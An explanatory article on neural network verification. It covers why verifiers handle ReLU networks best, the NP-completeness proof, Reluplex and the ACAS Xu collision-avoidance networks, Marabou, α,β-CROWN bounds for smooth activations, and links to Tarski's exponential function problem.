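# Why neural network verifiers work best on ReLU networks, and why practitioners struggle to use them

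## What a neural network verifier proves

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement for every input in a given range, or to find an input that violates the requirement. The requirement might be that a collision avoidance network never outputs "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is close and on a collision course, or that an image classifier's label stays the same when every pixel changes a little. Engineers usually check such requirements by running the network on data held back from training. A verifier instead analyzes all the inputs in the range at once, usually infinitely many.

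In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) date the earliest method they know of to 2001. It covered networks with a single hidden layer. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) describes one earlier approach tried on networks of 6 neurons and another that struggled with 26. Progress was slow until around 2017, when researchers began to handle larger networks by exploiting the structure of one popular kind, built from a simple function called ReLU. Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen participating tools.

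### Layers and activations

A feedforward network passes numbers from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer, without loops. Each unit in a hidden layer, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of values from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, the activation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced an early verifier of that name, write the step from layer i − 1 to layer i as

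V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i)

where V_i is the list of values in layer i, and training has set the weights W_i and the constants B_i. Everything inside the brackets is linear. The activation then acts on each entry separately.

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. A convolutional layer, the usual choice for images, slides a small filter over its input and reuses the same weights at each position. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives an example with four input values and a filter that reads two neighbours at a time. The filter is applied to (x1, x2), (x2, x3) and (x3, x4), so the layer's matrix has the rows (w1, w2, 0, 0), (0, w1, w2, 0) and (0, 0, w1, w2). The layer is still a linear map, with many zeros and repeated entries in its matrix, so Ehlers gives convolutional layers no special treatment. The practical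 difference is size. In the 2026 competition, the collision avoidance networks have 5 inputs and about 13,000 parameters, while the image classifier VGGNet16 has about 150,000 inputs and 138 million parameters.

Three activations matter most here:

- ReLU(x) = max(0, x)
- sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
- tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x))

ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. A neuron on the flat piece is inactive and outputs 0, while one on the sloping piece is active and passes its input on unchanged. For any fixed choice of which ReLUs are active, the whole network reduces to a linear function. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning it is made up of finitely many linear pieces. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth S-shaped curves, with outputs from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 1, respectively, so networks that use them have no such pieces.

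### The property

A verifier needs a property: a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs that must then hold. If f is the network, the question is whether

for all x: P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but produces an output that violates Q. Most verifiers read the network from an ONNX file, which stores its layers and weights. They read the property from a VNN-LIB file, which states the conditions on inputs and outputs as inequalities.

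The most studied property is local robustness. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define it around one given input x̂ as

for all x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

where ε limits how far the input may move and δ how far the output may move in response. For a classifier, what matters is usually the label. The condition then becomes that no pixel changes by more than ε and that the score of the correct label stays above every other score. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses ε = 2/255 and ε = 8/255 on small colour photographs, which is 2 or 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. A proof covers the neighbourhood of that one photograph and leaves all the others open.

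Testing cannot replace such a proof. Bunel and colleagues recall Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing software can reveal bugs but never their absence. A standard picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so testing every combination of just the lowest and highest permitted values for each pixel would require 2^784 pictures. Even that test could miss a failure at some value in between.

### Proved, violated, unknown

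A verifier may report that the property holds, return a counterexample, or stop or time out without an answer, which counts as "unknown". The output often seems reversed to newcomers because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, not the property the user wants to prove. "Unsat" means that no counterexample exists, so the property holds, and "sat" means that the verifier found one. A user can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but has to trust the verifier when it reports "unsat".

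A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. SobolBox, a 2026 competition entrant, is unsound. It samples inputs to search for the extremes of the output, and answers "unsat" if the range it has found contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The competition penalizes wrong answers heavily, deducting 150 points for each, while a correct answer earns 10 and "unknown" earns none.

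Even a sound proof usually applies to an idealised version of the network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that solvers often treat the network's values as exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. A property that holds by a very small margin in exact arithmetic could therefore fail in the deployed network.

### A proof by hand

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, which computes

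y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x).

The claim is that y ≤ 0.4. The true maximum of y is 0, so the claim holds by a margin of 0.4. The task is to prove it using steps that a program could also carry out on thousands of neurons.

The method that takes the least computation is to follow intervals through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since 2x lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting the smallest value of the second term from the largest value of the first gives y ≤ 1, which is too weak. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, when in fact the first term reaches 1 only at x = 1, where the second term is 2. Carrying bounds through a network like this is called bound propagation, and intervals are its simplest form.

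Bounds that depend on x keep some of the lost link. Ehlers encloses each ReLU in a triangle. Suppose that the input c of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Its output d then satisfies

d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, and d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

The first two inequalities follow the ReLU from below, and the third is the straight line that joins its endpoints. Replacing a nonlinear function by straight lines that bound it is a linear relaxation, and this one is known as the triangle relaxation. In the example it gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, while ReLU(2x) is at least 0 and at least 2x. Together these yield

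y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, 2x).

The right-hand side peaks at x = 0, where it equals 0.5. So y ≤ 0.5, and this bound is still 0.1 too high to prove the claim. The triangle allows the first neuron to output 0.5 at x = 0, although the real neuron outputs 0.

A linear programming solver finds that peak automatically, but such solvers become slow on large networks. Many tools therefore bound each neuron with just one line above and one below, then substitute these lines back, layer by layer, until only the input remains. The choice of line affects how tight the final bound is. With ReLU(2x) ≥ 0 as the lower line, the bound is y ≤ (x + 1)/2, which reaches 1 and is no better than the interval bound. With ReLU(2x) ≥ x/2, which also holds for every x, the x terms cancel and leave y ≤ 0.5.

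A tool that stopped here would be sound but incomplete. It could prove y ≤ 0.6, but it would have to answer "unknown" for y ≤ 0.4, even though that claim is also true.

Splitting the problem at x = 0 proves the claim. If x ≤ 0, both neurons are inactive and y = 0. If x ≥ 0, both are active and y = x − 2x = −x, which is at most 0. These two cases cover every input, so y always stays below 0.4.

This method, called branch and bound, splits a problem that the bounds cannot settle into smaller ones and bounds each again. Bunel and colleagues describe the general procedure. They first add the property to the network as an extra layer, here z = 0.4 − y, and then check whether z can fall below zero. The intervals give only z ≥ −0.6 and the triangles z ≥ −0.1, but after the split, z ≥ 0.4 in both halves. The program keeps a list of open sub-problems. It discards any whose lower bound is above zero,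 splits the rest, and tries individual inputs along the way. If an input makes z negative, it is a counterexample and the search ends.

A verifier can split the range of an input, or it can split a neuron into its active and inactive cases. The two are equivalent in the toy network. Bunel and colleagues found that input splitting works well on real networks with few inputs, and they developed a method of neuron splitting for convolutional networks with many. Fixing one neuron in the toy network also fixes the other, but in the worst case n ReLUs lead to 2^n sub-problems, as Katz and colleagues note. The number of sub-problems is still finite, and each fully split case is a linear program that a solver can decide exactly, so branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks. A sigmoid or tanh remains curved however often the verifier splits it. The enclosing lines get closer to the curve but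 never match it, so splitting may prove a property that holds with some margin, but it may not be able to prove one that holds with none.

### The claim about ReLU networks

After trying several verifiers on 79 image classifiers, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, confirmed "the notion that most algorithms only support ReLU-based networks". *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes a similar limitation in tools that support only ReLU, fully connected and convolutional layers, and reports that installing them and converting the network for them took substantial effort. The common view that verifiers handle little beyond ReLU networks and are hard to use combines several questions with different answers: what a program can decide in principle, what a tool accepts as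 input, what it can settle in the time available, and what a non-specialist can get it to do.

In principle, ReLU networks are easier to verify exactly. Verifying one is NP-complete, which means that a counterexample is easy to check but every known complete method can take exponential time in the worst case. For tanh and similar functions, whether any program can always decide the exact question depends on contested mathematical hypotheses, according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026). ReLU's advantage largely disappears once the user accepts a small tolerance. The paper defines a version of the problem in which the verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within a distance δ of the forbidden region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Cases in between are excluded. This version is NP-complete for tanh and sigmoid too. Exact answers are therefore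 harder to get for smooth activations, but that gives no reason for a tool to refuse such networks altogether.

Each verifier supports only the operations its developers have implemented. Among the 2026 entrants, Bright takes only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. α,β-CROWN, the winner, also takes sigmoid, tanh, recurrent networks and Transformers, the architecture behind language models. Some operations are unsupported even though they pose no new mathematical difficulty. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports that a family of leading bound propagation methods, including α-CROWN and β-CROWN, does not natively support PReLU or transposed convolution. PReLU is a ReLU whose negative side has a slope learned in training, so it still consists of two straight pieces, and a transposed convolution is linear.

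A verifier that can read a network may still fail to settle a question about it. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier faces exponential branch and bound in the worst case, while an incomplete one is faster but isn't guaranteed to give an answer. Each instance in the competition consists of one network, one property and one time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, but nearly a third of the track's instances concern the same sentence classifier, which has only about 4,000 parameters. Another benchmark contains six convolutional networks, all of which α,β-CROWN can read. For each network, the benchmark's creator deliberately included three robustness properties that the tool had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, along with others that it had settled in under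 ten.

These results also come from experts running their own tools. Competition teams see the benchmarks in advance and can adapt their code and settings to them. König and colleagues contrast these teams with practitioners, who typically run a verifier out of the box, have to work without features it doesn't implement, and may not be able to tune it.

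## Reluplex and the aircraft collision networks: why the tools began with ReLU

Before 2017, one line of research tried to verify sigmoid networks by approximation. As Katz and colleagues describe it, a program replaced each sigmoid with a chain of straight pieces and passed the result to a general-purpose solver. If the solver found a counterexample that existed only because of the approximation, the program refined the pieces and tried again. The method worked only on networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. A ReLU already consists of two straight pieces, so it needs no such approximation.

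### Two linear cases per neuron

Let b be the input to a ReLU and f its output. An active neuron satisfies b ≥ 0 and f = b, and an inactive neuron satisfies b ≤ 0 and f = 0. These are all linear equations or inequalities, as are the weighted sums between layers and typical properties such as "the first output is at most 1500". Once a verifier has chosen a state for every ReLU, it can therefore check for a counterexample with those states by solving a linear program. Solvers can do this in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem.

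Checking all 2^n combinations of states for n ReLUs is therefore a complete verification method, and it needs only a standard solver. On its own, it is infeasible for all but very small networks, because 300 ReLUs give about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

Some earlier work avoided checking many combinations of ReLU states by considering only input regions so small that no ReLU changes state inside them. One linear program is then enough for each region, but the regions may be much smaller than the ones an engineer cares about.

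### Why the problem is NP-complete

Probably no method can avoid the exponential worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues published a proof of this along with Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the proof.

A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer, which here means that a counterexample exists, has a short piece of evidence that a program can check quickly. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the evidence. Sälzer and Lange objected that nothing in the argument limits how many digits the counterexample needs. They instead used the states of the neurons, a list of which linear piece each neuron is on. Given this list, a single linear program can check whether a counterexample exists with those states. A standard theorem about linear programs then shows that if there is any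 counterexample, there is also a short one, which fills the gap in the original argument.

Their argument works for any activation made of finitely many straight pieces, not only ReLU. It also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of neurons with such activations. If that number stays below a fixed limit, exact verification takes polynomial time, however many inputs and outputs the network has. A verifier therefore removes most of the difficulty if it can quickly determine which straight piece most of these neurons are on.

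The other part of the proof shows that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a well-known problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues write true as 1 and false as 0, and build a network out of small components they call gadgets:

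- "not x" becomes 1 − x
- "q1 or q2 or q3" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)
- "all n clauses are true" becomes the sum of the n clause outputs, which must equal n

For the clause "a or b or not c", the gadget computes 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which is 0 when a and b are false and c is true, and 1 in the other seven cases. The ReLU is essential because the value inside it is negative when several parts of the clause are true, and replacing that value with zero keeps the output at exactly 1. The whole network can output n if and only if the formula has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and nobody knows of one.

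Network inputs are real numbers, so an input could be 0.5, which is neither true nor false. To rule this out, Katz and colleagues compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input x between 0 and 1, with ε very small, and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange report that this encoding is also flawed. At x = 0.5, both terms are 0, so the input meets the requirement. Requiring the result to equal ε exactly would leave only 0 and 1. The theorem still holds with this correction, and Sälzer and Lange strengthen it by showing that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

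Ladner and colleagues report that the creator of a benchmark in the 2026 competition used the gadgets to encode 100 random 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without. Since the right answers are known in advance, a wrong one exposes a bug in the verifier.

### How Reluplex searches

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to do much better on networks where most of the 2^n combinations never need checking. Reluplex extends simplex, the standard method for solving linear programs, and its name combines "ReLU" and "simplex".

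Simplex keeps a set of equations, called the tableau, along with a lower bound, an upper bound and a current value for every variable. Each equation has one variable on the left, whose value is calculated from those on the right. If a variable on the right is out of bounds, simplex changes it directly and recalculates the left-hand sides. If a variable on the left is out of bounds, simplex first rearranges the equation to swap it with one on the right, a step called a pivot. Each change may push another variable out of bounds, so the process repeats until all the variables are within bounds or simplex finds that the problem has no solution. There is no solution if a variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can move in the direction that would bring it back.

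Reluplex gives each ReLU a pair of variables, b for its input and f for its output. It lets f differ temporarily from max(0, b), just as simplex lets a variable temporarily violate its bounds. Once all the bounds hold, Reluplex picks a pair where f still differs from max(0, b) and repairs it by changing either b or f. If that breaks any bounds, it goes back to fixing them.

The example in the paper is a network with one input x and two hidden neurons. Their inputs are b1 = x and b2 = −x, and the output is y = f1 + f2. The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. The tableau starts as

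a1 = b1 − x, a2 = b2 + x, a3 = y − f1 − f2

where a1, a2 and a3 are helper variables whose lower and upper bounds are both 0, which forces the equations of the network to hold. Everything starts at 0, and the values then change as follows.

| Step | x | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a3 is 0.5 |
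| Pivot a3 with f1, reset a3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f1 differs from ReLU(b1) |
| Raise b1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a1 is 0.5 |
| Pivot a1 with x, reset a1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a2 is 0.5 |
| Pivot a2 with b2, reset a2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

In the third row, for instance, the pivot rearranges the last equation into f1 = y − f2 − a3. Setting a3 back to 0 makes f1 equal to 0.5. Reluplex ends its search at x = 0.5, which produces y = 0.5, without splitting on either ReLU.

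Proving that no solution exists usually takes more work. Suppose x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and we ask whether y can reach 1.5. Each hidden neuron can output up to 1, so the bounds alone allow y to be as large as 2. The solver therefore splits on the first neuron. If it is active, x is at least 0, which makes b2 zero or negative and f2 zero, so y is at most 1. If it is inactive, f1 is zero and y is again at most 1. Both cases contradict y ≥ 1.5, so the solver returns "unsat" after checking two cases instead of all four combinations of ReLU states.

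The step from "x is at least 0" to "f2 is zero" is an example of bound tightening, in which Reluplex uses the equations to narrow the range of each variable. If the range of b lies entirely on one side of zero, that ReLU has only one possible state and needs no split. On the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the states of the rest.

Reluplex also delays splitting. In the experiments, it split on a ReLU only after repairing the same pair five times, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by trial. If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the current branch has no solution and Reluplex backtracks. It can undo several splits at once if the contradiction follows from an early one. In the worst case, it still splits on every ReLU.

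The proof that Reluplex is sound assumes exact arithmetic, but the implementation used rounded numbers. A large network can require millions of pivots, and exact fractions would have made each at least ten times slower. The program checked the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the tableau if the error exceeded 10^−6. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

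### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing at the time. An early design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The developers explored neural networks as a smaller replacement and produced 45 that take up less than 3 megabytes in total.

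Each of the 45 networks covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. Each network is fully connected, with 300 ReLUs across six hidden layers.

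Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on two of these networks. Four were SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together, and the fifth was Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. The comparison used eight simple questions about whether a certain output could reach a certain value, with a four-hour limit.

| Solver | Questions answered, out of 8 | Time per answer |
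|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 34 minutes and 2.7 hours |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi's logs show that it was quick whenever it could answer without splitting into cases and timed out whenever it had to split. But the comparison covered only eight questions, and the answer to all of them was "yes", so it tested how well the solvers find solutions, not how well they prove that there are none.

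The main experiment did require proofs. It used ten properties, some of which apply to most of the networks and others to just one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for clear of conflict is at most 1500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
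| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never clear of conflict | 42 | all proved | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
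| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder near after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in another network: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 6 hours |

That makes 171 pairs of a network and a property. Reluplex proved the property for 130 of them, refuted it for 36 and left 5 open. The runs that finished took about ten days of computing in total. The number of splits stayed far below the theoretical maximum. Property 1 required about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, and for every property, splits were nested at most 69 deep, out of a possible 300.

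The refutations had two causes. Property 2 failed on 35 networks because they strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the requirement was wrong. The counterexample to property 8 was a mismatch between the network and the original table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues write that retraining would address it.

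### Why this task suited the method

The task had several features that many other applications lack. Engineers could write down what they wanted. Property 3, for example, covers every encounter in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, lies within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead and is coming almost directly towards the aircraft, with the intruder flying at 960 feet per second or more and the aircraft at 980 or more. Aviation engineers already work with these quantities, and a few inequalities describe the whole situation. No comparable list of inequalities on pixels picks out the pictures that contain a pedestrian. The developers could also compare a suspicious output with the original table.

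The networks were also small, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. A follow-up paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), reports that the implementation could check local robustness for networks of up to several hundred neurons. For global robustness, which compares any two nearby inputs in a region, the limit was a few dozen neurons because the check requires two copies of the network.

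The size of the input region also matters, because narrow input ranges let the bounds fix many ReLUs before any splitting begins. In the original experiments, proving that the advisory stays the same around one test point took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01, and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, when each could change by up to 0.1. Property 7, the only one for which Reluplex got no answer, covers every direction and heading, distances up to 60,760 feet and a wide range of speeds.

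Even a full set of proofs would not have shown that the aircraft avoid each other. Each property concerns one network's response at one moment, but in a real encounter the aircraft turns, its position changes, and the next advisory may come from a different network. Katz and colleagues left the question of whole encounters for future work. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) verified the networks and the aircraft's motion together as a closed loop and concluded that the compressed system was unsafe.

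### The same networks in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks have become a standard test for verifiers. The competition now checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. In 2026 each instance had a time limit of 116 seconds.

Three tools settled all 186 cases, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List, and Vibecheck from Stony Brook University. Each proved 139 and refuted 47. Nine of the thirteen entrants settled at least 95%, although two of these, nnenum and ACT, also gave answers that the organizers penalized as wrong. With a limit of 116 seconds per case, the whole set takes at most six hours.

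Part of this improvement comes from hardware, since the three leading tools ran on machines with graphics processors. Developers have also had nine years to tune their programs on these networks. But splitting into cases still matters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that looks for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits, settled only 92 of the 186 instances.

### Marabou: beyond ReLU

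Katz and colleagues speculated in 2017 that their approach would extend to other piecewise linear functions, such as max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values. They and others later rewrote Reluplex from scratch as Marabou, which at first accepted only ReLU and max. The version described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) accepts twelve kinds of constraint, but does not support them all equally.

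| Function | Bounds | Exact case splitting | Refinement of curves | Proof certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, max, absolute value, sign, "or" of linear conditions | yes | yes | not needed | yes |
| Rounding, clipping to a range | yes | yes | not needed | no |
| Sigmoid, tanh | yes | no | yes | no |
| Softmax, product of two variables | yes | no | no | no |

The top two rows support the speculation. An absolute value has two straight pieces, like a ReLU, and a rounding function on a bounded range has finitely many. Marabou represents them all through a common programming interface, so the search procedure can handle them in the same way. With smooth functions, Marabou can only enclose the curve. For sigmoid and tanh, it can then tighten the enclosure wherever a supposed counterexample doesn't lie on the real curve, which resembles what researchers were doing before 2017.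 Marabou also bounds softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, but doesn't refine those bounds in this way. "Supports sigmoid" and "supports ReLU" therefore mean different things even within a single tool.

Marabou also accepts networks that are awkward to store in an ONNX file, but users have to encode the constraints by hand through its Python interface. One team did this for Decima, a network that schedules jobs on computing clusters and works on graphs instead of fixed lists of numbers. The team checked whether cluster users could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved that they could not for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, and found violations for some of the others.

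Marabou's default settings keep little of the original algorithm. It still splits into cases, but a procedure called DeepSoI has replaced the one-at-a-time repair of broken pairs. DeepSoI adds up how far all the ReLU constraints are from holding and tries to reduce the total to zero. Wu and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure. Marabou also recomputes bounds through the whole network each time the search reaches a new state. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 instances, and at least ten times as fast on 263.

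The certificates in the last column of the table let a user check each "unsat" answer, which the 2017 results required them to take on trust. When a linear program has no solution, some weighted combination of its equations contradicts the bounds on the variables. Marabou can record that combination for every branch of the search, and a separate program then checks each branch. Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu instances, with little extra running time. (An instance with a counterexample needs no certificate.) The option works with only some of Marabou's features, and doesn't support parallel solving, for example.

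Marabou came second in the 2023 competition, settling 594 instances to α,β-CROWN's 721, and scored highest among the tools that ran without a graphics processor. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to larger networks, where tools that use graphics processors have a clear advantage. Marabou did not enter in 2026.

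## α,β-CROWN: extending verification to sigmoid, tanh and attention

Marabou started as an exact solver for ReLU networks, and its developers added bounds for curved functions later. α,β-CROWN, which beat it in 2023, was developed in the opposite order. Its oldest part, CROWN, computes quick bounds for both ReLU and curved activations. Its developers added case splitting later, first for ReLU and then for almost any function.

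### Two lines around tanh

Suppose a neuron applies tanh to an input x, and earlier bounds place x between −1 and 2. The verifier needs one straight line above the curve over this whole range and another below it. The tanh curve bends upwards left of zero and downwards right of zero, so the line through its two endpoints crosses it.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, the paper that introduced CROWN, start the upper line at the left end of the curve and let it touch the curve at a point d to the right of zero. At that point the line and the curve have the same slope:

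(tanh d − tanh(−1)) / (d + 1) = 1 − tanh² d.

This equation has no neat solution, but a numerical search gives d ≈ 0.458, where the slope is 0.816. The lower line is the mirror image of this construction. It starts at the right end of the curve and touches it at d ≈ −0.770, with slope 0.582. Together they give

0.582x − 0.200 ≤ tanh x ≤ 0.816x + 0.055.

The two lines are 0.02 apart at x = −1 and 0.72 apart at x = 2, where the upper line reaches 1.69 even though tanh never exceeds 1.

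Splitting the range at 0 gives two pieces, and the curve bends only one way on each. The line through a piece's endpoints therefore bounds the curve from one side, and any tangent within the piece bounds it from the other. The tangent at the midpoint leaves the smallest area between the two lines.

| Range of x | Lower line | Upper line | Widest gap | Area between the lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
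| −1 to 2 | 0.582x − 0.200 | 0.816x + 0.055 | 0.72 | 1.11 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.786x − 0.070 | 0.761x | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.482x | 0.420x + 0.342 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The split reduces the total area from 1.11 to 0.64. The triangle relaxation of a ReLU on the same range has an area of 1, so the two functions start out about equally hard to enclose. After a split at 0, the ReLU is exactly linear on each side and its area drops to zero, but the tanh needs further splits. Splitting the right-hand piece again at x = 1 cuts its widest gap from 0.34 to 0.09. In general, halving a short range divides the gap by about four, but the gap never reaches zero.

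### Properties that hold only narrowly

The remaining gaps matter when a property holds by a small margin. Each neuron's gap, multiplied by the weights that follow it, adds to the error in the final bound, and the verifier succeeds once this error is smaller than the margin. Because the gap shrinks with the square of a piece's width, a margin 100 times smaller requires pieces about 10 times narrower. If several neurons must be split at once, their numbers of pieces multiply together to give the number of combinations to check.

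If the margin is exactly zero, the lower bound may keep rising towards zero until the tool times out, and a search for counterexamples will also find nothing.

Tool developers therefore distinguish between supporting an activation function and being complete for it. PyRAT's team, for example, lists sigmoid and softmax among the functions the tool supports but claims completeness only for ReLU-based networks, in a description reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025).

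### The exponential function problem

A cleverer method than splitting might settle even the narrowest tanh property. Whether such a method exists is linked to a question that the logician Alfred Tarski asked in the mid-twentieth century. Tarski had found a procedure that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives, "for all" and "there exists". He asked whether a procedure could still exist if the statements could also use the exponential function.

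*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that a program can always decide verification for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations if and only if a program can answer Tarski's question. NLReLU is the function ln(ReLU(x) + 1), and few networks use it.

One direction of the proof is short. A sigmoid neuron y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) satisfies

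(e^x + 1) · y = e^x,

and a similar equation describes tanh. Replacing every activation in this way turns a verification question into a statement about real numbers with exponentials, so a procedure for such statements would also verify the network.

For the other direction, Isac and colleagues have to build exponentials and multiplication out of activations. A verification question can fix the output of a neuron and ask for an input that produces it, which amounts to using the activation's inverse. For x between 0 and 1, the three useful functions are

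- inverse sigmoid: ln x − ln(1 − x)
- twice the inverse tanh: ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
- NLReLU: ln(1 + x)

The inverse sigmoid of x, minus twice the inverse tanh of x, plus NLReLU(x), equals ln x. For x above 1, NLReLU(x − 1) equals ln x. Multiplication then follows from ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. The rest of the proof relies on an earlier theorem, by the logicians Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie, that a restricted form of the exponential is enough.

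The construction doesn't work without NLReLU. For networks that use only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the paper therefore proves only that verification is decidable if Tarski's question has a positive answer. If the answer is negative, it remains open whether verification of those networks is decidable. Isac and colleagues name the removal of NLReLU as a goal for later work, and cite an earlier result that verification is decidable for sigmoidal networks with a single hidden layer.

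Most evidence suggests that the answer to Tarski's question is yes. Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that the procedure exists if the real form of Schanuel's conjecture is true (*On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, 2026). Roughly, under this conjecture, the only algebraic coincidences among exponentials are those that follow from rules such as e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b. Such coincidences matter because a computer can calculate enough digits to show that a number differs from zero, but cannot show this way that it equals zero. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still described a positive answer to Tarski's question as a conjecture, and *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026) still treated Schanuel's conjecture as unproved.

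A proof about a tanh network is reliable whatever the answer to Tarski's question, because the property holds if CROWN's lower bound is above zero. The theorem also assumes that networks compute with exact real numbers. A deployed network has finitely many possible floating-point inputs, so a program could in principle try them all, although not in any practical amount of time.

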